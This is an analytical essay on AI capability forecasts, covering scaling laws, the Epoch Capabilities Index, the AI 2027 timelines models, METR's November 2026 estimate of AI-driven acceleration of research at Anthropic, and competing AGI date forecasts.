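The claim that bigger models get predictably better rests on scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022 and named it after Chinchilla, a model they trained to test it:

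*L* = *E* + *A*/*Nᵅ* + *B*/*Dᵝ*

*L* is the prediction error, the average of −log *p* for the correct tokens of new text. *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and training text, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. *A* and *B* set how much error comes from having too few weights and too little text, and the exponents α and β set how quickly each part shrinks as *N* and *D* grow. Hoffmann's team estimated *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Later researchers disputed these values, so the results below are only illustrative.

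Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, so a company with a fixed amount of computing power has to choose between a larger model and more text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens, for which the error formula gives 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.25 = 1.99. Most of the avoidable error came from too little text. Chinchilla used about the same amount of computing power with only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 1.94. The error formula implies that companies should increase weights and text at about the same rate.

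Training Chinchilla with ten times the computing power, using √10 times as many weights and √10 times as much text, would lower its predicted error from 1.94 to 1.86. With 100,000 times the computing power, Aschenbrenner's total, the predicted error would fall to 1.73. The probability the model typically assigns to the correct token (the geometric mean) would then rise from 14.4% to 17.7%, and it could never exceed 18.5%.

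### Why the prediction error does not show which abilities will appear

Whether such a small improvement makes a model a better researcher depends on which tokens it predicts better, and the formula gives only the average error. An ability might matter for only one token in 10,000, such as the word in a detective story that reveals who knew about the will. If acquiring that ability raises the probability the model assigns to those tokens from 10% to 90%, its average error falls by only ln(9)/10,000, or about 0.0002. The tenfold increase in computing power lowered the error by more than 300 times as much. A model could therefore gain or lack many such abilities without a visible change in the curve.

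Scores can also jump when the underlying improvement is smooth, because small gains in accuracy on each token compound over a long answer, as they do over the steps of a plan. A test that gives no partial credit would show scores near zero and then a sudden rise.

Situational Awareness deals with this second problem by changing the measure. OpenAI had found a steady trend in GPT-4's coding ability across six orders of magnitude of computing power by averaging the logarithm of the model's success rate on each problem. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, which makes early progress visible. This works for tasks that smaller models can occasionally do and that a program can score thousands of times. Nobody had such a curve for the ability to choose a research question. Some trends also change direction, as the one on the hindsight neglect task did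 with GPT-4.

### Marcus and LeCun

Soon after GPT-4's release in March 2023, Gary Marcus wrote an essay, republished by Communications of the ACM, that called the model both amazing and a failure. A year earlier, he had argued that deep learning was "hitting a wall" on truthfulness and reliability. He thought GPT-4 had the same limits as its predecessors and was only quantitatively better. It still invented facts, needed frequent retraining to keep up with the news, and was not reliable enough to guide robots or scientific discovery.

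Marcus's doubt about discovery has held up poorly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model had helped solve long-standing mathematical problems by its release. His complaint about reliability has held up better. During 2026, OpenAI's agents became able to complete many more long tasks but did not become much more reliable on short ones. The objection that models are "only quantitatively better" is weak against Aschenbrenner, though, because his whole argument is that quantitative improvements add up.

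Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had a deeper objection. He thought that work on language models led away from human-level AI. In a 2022 paper, he proposed building systems around a world model, a component that predicts how the world will change after an action. Such a system could compare the predicted results of different actions before choosing one. It would predict in abstract terms, such as "the cup will fall", without having to predict every pixel or word. LeCun thought people learn their world model mostly by watching and acting, and that text leaves out too much of what it contains.

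That same year, he predicted that even a "GPT-5000" would not be able to reason about physical interactions, such as what happens to an object on a table when someone pushes the table. Aschenbrenner replied that a year later, GPT-4 did this easily. His reply refutes the prediction about text, but not the whole objection. In October 2025, the best models were still only slightly better than chance at judging whether events in a video were physically possible. But GPT-6 Astra's model of the guards in its ARC-AGI-3 maze game shows that it could build a world model when it needed one, at least for a small world with fixed rules.

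### The supply of text and the disappointment with larger models

Aschenbrenner himself thought that a shortage of text could prove his forecast wrong. Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, held more than 100 trillion, but removing duplicates left about 30 trillion. By the Chinchilla rule, a model with 100 times Llama 3's training compute should be trained on ten times as much text, or 150 trillion tokens. Companies can reuse the same text, but by the 16th repetition, further passes add almost nothing. If the supply stayed at 30 trillion tokens, the error predicted by the formula would be 1.76 even for an infinitely large model.

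Leopold Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance things stall out" because of a shortage of training data, but he expected companies to find a way around it. He argued that language models skim a textbook once, whereas a student stops to think, tries the exercises and fails before the material makes sense. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned by imitating human Go players, then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself. Aschenbrenner considered finding an equivalent of that second stage for language models a key research problem.

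By November 2024, the gains from larger pretraining runs seemed to be shrinking. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whom Aschenbrenner had quoted at the start of his essay, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. In February 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then and its last major one without reasoning training. It scored lower on Epoch's index of general capabilities than o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

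### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index combines results from many benchmarks. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains. A standard formula of this kind predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a* (*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability approaches difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. Epoch estimates these values together from the available results, so a model can have a capability score without having taken every test. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and has no maximum. The index can therefore show whether progress sped up, but not how much remains before AGI.

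| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 129 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 138 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Aschenbrenner wrote at the end of a slow year. The best score had risen by only a few points, and some people were announcing stagnation. Epoch AI finds that the best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while the best reasoning models have since improved by 14 points a year. GPT-4.5 was about two points above the trend for non-reasoning models, but it disappointed people, mainly because reasoning models were improving so much faster.

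If the best models had continued to gain 6 points a year, the record would now be about 146, below GPT-5's score, but it is actually 174. This doesn't show that reasoning training caused the whole difference, because, as Epoch AI points out, developers also began to use more reinforcement learning, long chains of thought, and more computing power per answer, all within a few months. An earlier Epoch analysis put the acceleration in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out, so either that date is imprecise or something else also contributed.

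Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, one of the four measures in Epoch's study. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem, without outside tools. Progress may have stayed steady because developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, though Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. Even among the best models, the index hides differences between subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, compared with 167 for Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

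### Bigger models and new training methods compared

Some pairs of models in Epoch's data come close to a controlled experiment, because the developer changed mainly one thing.

| What changed | Models compared | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training added | DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 133 → 140 |
| Reasoning version of the same model | Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking | 139 → 145 |
| Nearly nine times as many weights | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | 115 → 125 |
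| Nearly six times as many weights | Llama 3.1 70B and 405B | 125 → 129 |

DeepSeek built R1 from the pretrained weights of V3 and released it less than a month later. The gain of nearly 7 points was about what the best non-reasoning models achieved in a year. Size clearly mattered too, as the Llama models show, but the second increase bought much less than the first. (The margins of error of the two larger models overlap, so the exact difference is uncertain.)

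New methods can also make up for a large difference in size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 20 billion weights, scored 137 in August 2025, about the same as GPT-4.5. Pretraining still mattered, because reinforcement learning can only reward good reasoning that a model sometimes produces, and a model without enough knowledge may never produce it. R1 started from one of the strongest pretrained models of its time.

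The causes are harder to separate in the newest models. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in both pretraining and reinforcement learning, without stating how much each contributed. Reinforcement learning also takes computing power, so whether scaling has continued depends on the definition. Training ever larger models to predict text had fallen behind by the end of 2024, but scaling has continued in the broader sense of using more computing power for whichever kind of training works best.

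### Whether reinforcement learning will run out of room

The rapid gains from reinforcement learning could be temporary because it began as a small part of training. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning, and its total training compute triples every year. It can increase the compute for reinforcement learning tenfold each year for three years, by which time reinforcement learning uses 37% of the total. A fourth tenfold increase would need more than the total. From then on, the compute for reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the total.

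The essay on METR's January 2026 update used this argument to predict a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. Popst, an online commenter, similarly argued that companies had been scaling up expensive methods from very low starting levels. He added that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, so the tools could not have caused it.

The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. Epoch's trend for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June, predicted a score of about 168 in early November, with a 90% interval from about 164 to 174. Astra's 166 in September was close to the trend, but the 174 that Mantell and Stewart report for Fable 5.2 is at the top of the interval. The time horizons METR measures were also still growing quickly.

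One high score is not enough to show that progress has accelerated again or to refute the argument. Companies do not publish how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to the limit. Larger pretraining runs, more efficient methods or AI help with research may also have kept progress going. The prediction could still come true by the end of 2027.

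Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument about a longer period. He expected effective compute to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude during the 2020s, then much more slowly. By the end of the decade, companies might be building computing clusters that cost $100 billion or even $1 trillion, and could not keep multiplying their spending. They would also have made most of the one-off gains from designing chips specifically for AI. He thought that if AGI had not arrived within five to ten years, it might be a long way off.

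### The forecast with a year to go

More than three-quarters of the period between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027 has passed. Aschenbrenner's rate for computing power looks roughly right, perhaps slightly high. Mantell and Stewart report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, compared with his 0.5. Over the full period, that slower rate would produce about an 80-fold increase instead of a 250-fold one. But these figures cover all new AI chips, including those that serve customers, and a company could increase its largest training run faster by giving it a bigger share of its chips.

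His estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is harder to check. Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion weights, scored 131 on Epoch's index in December 2024, slightly more than the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from five months earlier. Such cases are consistent with rapid progress in efficiency, but they don't establish a yearly rate, partly because Microsoft trained Phi-4 on a lot of text generated by larger models, and the comparison leaves out the compute used to make those models.

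The forecast was most accurate about the improvements he did not count in his total. Three months after he wrote that some reinforcement learning might teach models to plan, search for solutions and correct their errors, OpenAI released o1-preview. Models have since learned to use computers, and the best can finish some software tasks that take people days. He was less accurate about the effort this would take. He thought "relatively small" algorithmic improvements might be enough, but OpenAI now lists reinforcement learning among its large investments.

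Onboarding models has gone worse than he expected. He thought very long contexts might let a model get up to speed as a new employee does, and models can now read a company's documents and keep notes. But they still carry over far less from one month of work to the next than a person does. The "drop-in remote worker" he expected has not arrived. Hong found that even the top two models on Epoch's index fell short of the standard for an Epoch employee, so the scores his method predicts best are a poor guide to whether a model can do the job he was forecasting.

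His central claim was that a model could do all the work of an AI researcher by the end of 2027. No public model can do this as of December 2026, but a year remains. Fast progress on checkable tasks makes the claim more plausible than it looked in 2024, while the models' weak research judgment counts against it. Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure. The forecast may therefore be difficult to settle even at the end of 2027, unless companies have by then let models run whole research projects and published the results.

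## Forecasts based on lists of gaps, and AI that speeds up AI research

Aschenbrenner projected the growth of effective compute and assumed that the missing abilities would follow. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published in April alongside the *AI 2027* scenario, started from the missing abilities instead. Its "benchmarks and gaps" model listed what an AI would still lack after mastering a hard benchmark, estimated how many months of progress each gap would take, and added up the months.

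Their target was a "superhuman coder", which is less than AGI. A company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The agents would run experiments but would not have to choose which were worth doing.

### Seven gaps between a benchmark and a job

The model starts with RE-Bench, a set of tasks that resemble the work of research engineers at AI companies, such as making a program run faster. Software scores each solution, and an agent can check its score at any time. The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about 0.6 by taking the best of several attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic counted RE-Bench as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best person could achieve. A curve fitted to past record scores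 reaches that level sometime in 2026.

Saturating RE-Bench would show only that a system can handle fairly short tasks with little code and constant feedback. The table gives the forecasters' median estimates of how many months each remaining gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made its own estimates.

| Gap | What the AI must also handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
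|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Clearly specified projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback | A vague description and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several projects whose code has to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
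| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the forecasters overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Total | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The time-horizon estimate was based on the most data. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that an AI at saturation would have an 80% horizon of about 2.5 hours. Reaching a working month of 167 hours from there takes about six doublings, or 18 months at three months per doubling. By September 2026, the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, according to the estimate Naam used, so they had completed more than half of the six doublings.

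The feedback estimate was much looser. Lifland used OpenAI's o3-mini to multiply several guessed ranges, and kept the result of 0.8 to 45 months because it seemed roughly right. He also admitted that progress on easily checked tasks kept surprising him, but that its effect on real work was smaller than he expected.

FutureSearch expected the time-horizon gap to close sooner than Lifland did, but its total estimate was 32 months longer, mostly because it allowed more time for feedback, complexity and overlooked gaps. Time horizons have since grown quickly while models remain weak at judgment tasks, which favours FutureSearch's ordering of the difficulties.

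### From months of progress to a date

If models saturate RE-Bench in mid-2026, Lifland's 42.5 months would end in early 2030 at the 2024 pace of progress. But in the forecasting model, AI speeds up research as it improves. The middle of the forecasters' range is algorithmic progress that is 17% faster at saturation, and Lifland thought a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. Half of all progress in the model comes from algorithms and half from computing power, so the overall pace rises from (1.17 + 1)/2 = 1.09 times the 2024 pace at saturation to (8.5 + 1)/2 = 4.75 times with a superhuman coder.

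If the pace rises exponentially as the AI crosses the gaps, the time needed is

*T* = *G* × (1/*r*₀ − 1/*r*₁) / ln(*r*₁/*r*₀)

Here *G* is the total gap, *r*₀ the pace at the start and *r*₁ the pace at the end. With *G* = 42.5 months, *T* is about 20.5 months. The first half of the gap takes 14 months and the second half less than seven, so the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028. Lifland's median in the full simulation was December 2028. That date is later partly because the estimates are skewed. A gap with a median of six months might take 45 months, but it cannot take less than zero.

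In this calculation, help from AI halves the wait without making any gap smaller. The same would apply to gaps that are not in the table. If AI doubled the speed of research, the breakthrough in memory that Khoja's forecast depends on might arrive in half the time, and so might a way to train models on judgment tasks. The wait would shorten less for gaps that require a larger computing cluster or results that come in slowly from the outside world.

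### titotal's critique and other objections

The blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast in 2025. One of its main targets was an assumption about time horizons. This assumption matters most in a simpler model that Lifland and Jurkovic published with the list of gaps. That model extends METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes to the horizon a superhuman coder would need, which Lifland estimated at ten working years. This takes about 16 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, the trend reaches that horizon after 73 months, in 2031.

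Lifland also gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The doublings would then take only 37 months, and even an infinite number of them would take 45 months, because 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45. The starting point therefore hardly matters. If the best AI of 2025 had a horizon of one second instead of 15 minutes, the superhuman coder would arrive only five months later. titotal argued that there was not much support in theory or data for a curve that affects the answer so strongly.

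Lifland answered part of this in his notes on the model. He wrote that anyone who lowered the starting horizon should also lower the chance that each doubling takes less time than the last, because the case for such speedups is stronger at long horizons. A person who can manage a one-month project probably needs to learn little more to manage a two-month one. He added that the assumption matters much less in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which he trusted more. That is a fair defence of the benchmarks-and-gaps model, but it also means the simpler model was weak support for an early date. Lifland told titotal that he would make several changes in response.

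He had already revised both models in May 2025, after comments from Peter Johnson. The largest change was to account for diminishing returns to research, and the median forecast of the benchmarks-and-gaps model moved from December 2028 to March 2030.

*Comments on AI 2027* makes the broader objection that people are bad at guessing what a job requires and find new gaps once AI has closed the old ones. One reply was that earlier benchmarks were more obviously far from the final goal. The objection still has force, because in two years models went from failing ARC-AGI puzzles to nearly solving them, and the next gap turned out to be games without instructions. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for everything he had overlooked, only 13% of his total. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* points out that even a narrow assignment to speed up one piece of code requires a team of agents to pick an approach, divide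 the work and fit the results together, which a list of gaps can miss.

### The AI Futures Project's later model

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published a new forecasting model in December 2025. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 because METR's time horizons had been growing faster than he expected and Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

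By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains a simple version in which the gain, defined as the speed-up minus one, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that programmers at the leading companies worked at twice their unaided speed, that the gain doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would require a 20-fold speed-up. The gain must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, so the forecast is May 2028.

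The present speed-up is uncertain. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 in an April survey, while METR's trial with outside developers found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR (2026) considers these figures too low, because many developers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI. The forecast date would move to May 2029 with a starting speed-up of 1.2, or to September 2027 with one of 4.

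In their complete forecasts, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had estimated progress at 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario, and in August the group estimated 70–90%.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence on the speed-up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a speed-up near 1.3 or 3 times.

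The public part of the evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

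METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR could confidently rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause. That leaves other possibilities, such as better ideas from people. Critics of *AI 2027* could point to a recent example, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Anthropic had said the gains it could identify in the model came from human research, and *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes its explanation that its researchers had made those advances "without significant aid from the AI models available at the time". METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration of late 2025, but its 80% estimate refers to the pace a year later.

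Outsiders cannot check that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

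The conclusion is more credible because METR took no payment from Anthropic and criticised the company in a companion paper. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The conclusion is also more credible because it surprised people who knew the subject well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. But Mowshowitz also points out that the public models alone could be read as one jump, at Mythos, on an otherwise unchanged trend, and the acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

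The finding covers well-specified tasks and does not mean that AI does the research alone. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Cotra's calculation of the gain in research labour

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out the size of this speedup in two steps.

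Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute, and AI has sped up only the algorithmic progress. If each used to supply half of the total, algorithms must advance three times as fast to double it while compute's contribution stays the same (from 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 to 1.5 + 0.5 = 2). If algorithms used to supply two-thirds, they must advance 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

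Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so extra labour alone brings a smaller gain. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, in a formula that economists call Cobb-Douglas:

research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

If AI does not change the amount of experiment compute, doubling the effort takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. A doubled pace therefore implies a four- to ninefold gain in labour. Cotra thinks the current gain may be closer to tenfold, because a faster pace uses up the easy discoveries sooner and the next ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

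A tenfold gain would be like giving each researcher ten working days in every calendar day. Hiring nine more people for every researcher would achieve less, because people in large teams slow each other down.

The estimated labour gain depends heavily on the starting figure for the pace of progress. With equal shares for algorithms and compute, a pace 1.3 times the old one, near the bottom of METR's range, implies a labour gain of about 2.6, while a pace 3 times the old one implies a gain of 25. The estimate also depends on the formula. If labour mattered more than experiments, and so had an exponent of three-quarters instead of one-half, Cotra's range of four to nine would shrink to between 2.5 and 4.3.

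Other evidence suggests a large gain, but not necessarily a tenfold one. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that researchers became more than twice as productive, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. When Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that AI was very unlikely to be as useful as making everyone four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.

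The weak judgment of today's models is another reason to be cautious about the tenfold figure. If researchers spent a fifth of their time on decisions that AI could not speed up, and kept the same mix of work, they could work at most five times as fast. They might get past that limit by changing the mix, for instance by running 20 small experiments instead of debating which one to run. But this would use more compute for experiments, which the formula holds fixed.

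### The forecasts of November 2026

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

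They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call it Top-Expert-Dominating AI, because it would be better than the top human experts at virtually every task.

The group calculates that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. (If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, the speed-up is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) That put the real speed-up five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026.

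They then kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher became February 2027. The median was later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, a condition that implies slower growth. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic or on METR's reading of that data. Filtering the simulations also relies heavily on one uncertain measurement. When a result is very unlikely under a model and the measurement has a range from 1.3 to 3, the true value is probably somewhat lower than the measured one. The forecasters wrote that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

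### Whether faster research will keep getting faster

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed one Gemini 4 model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

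This is the best evidence that writing code faster need not lead to better models sooner. It doesn't contradict METR, which studied another company and found a smaller acceleration when it included all developers. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's report strongly supports the conclusion that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than expected. He finds only moderate support for the separate conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even with fixed computing power.

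AI that speeds up AI research leads to runaway acceleration only if the amount of research done per year grows by a larger factor with each improvement than the amount needed for the next one. Suppose AI's capability doubles in a year, and each doubling also doubles the research done per year. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 1.5/2 of a year, or nine months, and the third takes less than seven months. If each needs 2.5 times as much, the second takes 15 months, and progress slows down even though AI does more and more of the research.

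Davidson's main doubt is whether a shortage of experiments will limit progress. Some economists hold that the scarcer input limits output, so extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. A doubled pace of progress without faster growth in compute is strong evidence against this. But the shortage could still appear later, when labour has grown a hundredfold and the number of experiments has not. Cotra's formula assumes no such limit, since a hundred times the labour always produces ten times the research effort. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. METR found no bottleneck ahead, which is evidence against both worries, though Anthropic redacted the details.

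Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, even without runaway acceleration. On that view, the remaining gaps would close sooner, but the pace would eventually level off.

### Current dates and what they refer to

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis cofounded DeepMind, and their forecasts differ partly because they set different standards for AGI. Digg reported in November 2026 that Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI", an AI that can do the cognitive things people can typically do, before 2028 at more than 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%. Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities. One of his proposed tests, which few humans could pass, is whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. The Free Press Journal reported in October that he expected AGI within two to three years.

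Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast in October 2025, a year before METR's report, that AGI was about a decade away. He defined AGI as an AI that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person, and he named the lack of continual learning as one of the obstacles.

| Source and date | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, November 2026 | AI with typical human cognitive abilities | Over 50% before 2028 |
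| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028–2029 |
| Metaculus, December 2025 | One AI that passes a fixed set of tests | Median October 2027 |
| Karpathy, October 2025 | AI that can do any economically valuable task | About 2035 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
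| The same survey | Machines that could fully automate every occupation | Median 2116 |

Differences in definition do not explain all of the spread in forecast dates. The AI Futures Project uses a more demanding definition than Legg or Karpathy, yet its date is close to Legg's and far earlier than Karpathy's. The forecasting site Metaculus uses the easiest standard, "weakly general AI", whose tests include a school mathematics exam and an old video game.

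The survey figures come from *Futures of Intelligence* (2026), which attributes the 69-year difference between them to the definition. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also automate every occupation. The researchers' answers seem to have depended on the question's wording, so both medians are poor guides. The researchers also answered before the first reasoning models came out.

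Forecasts about the near future are easier to check, and they have missed in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters expected a score of 88% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking. Anthropic has made the bolder prediction that "powerful AI" will arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave that a chance of about 6%. This estimate used a stricter definition of "powerful AI" and was made before METR's report.
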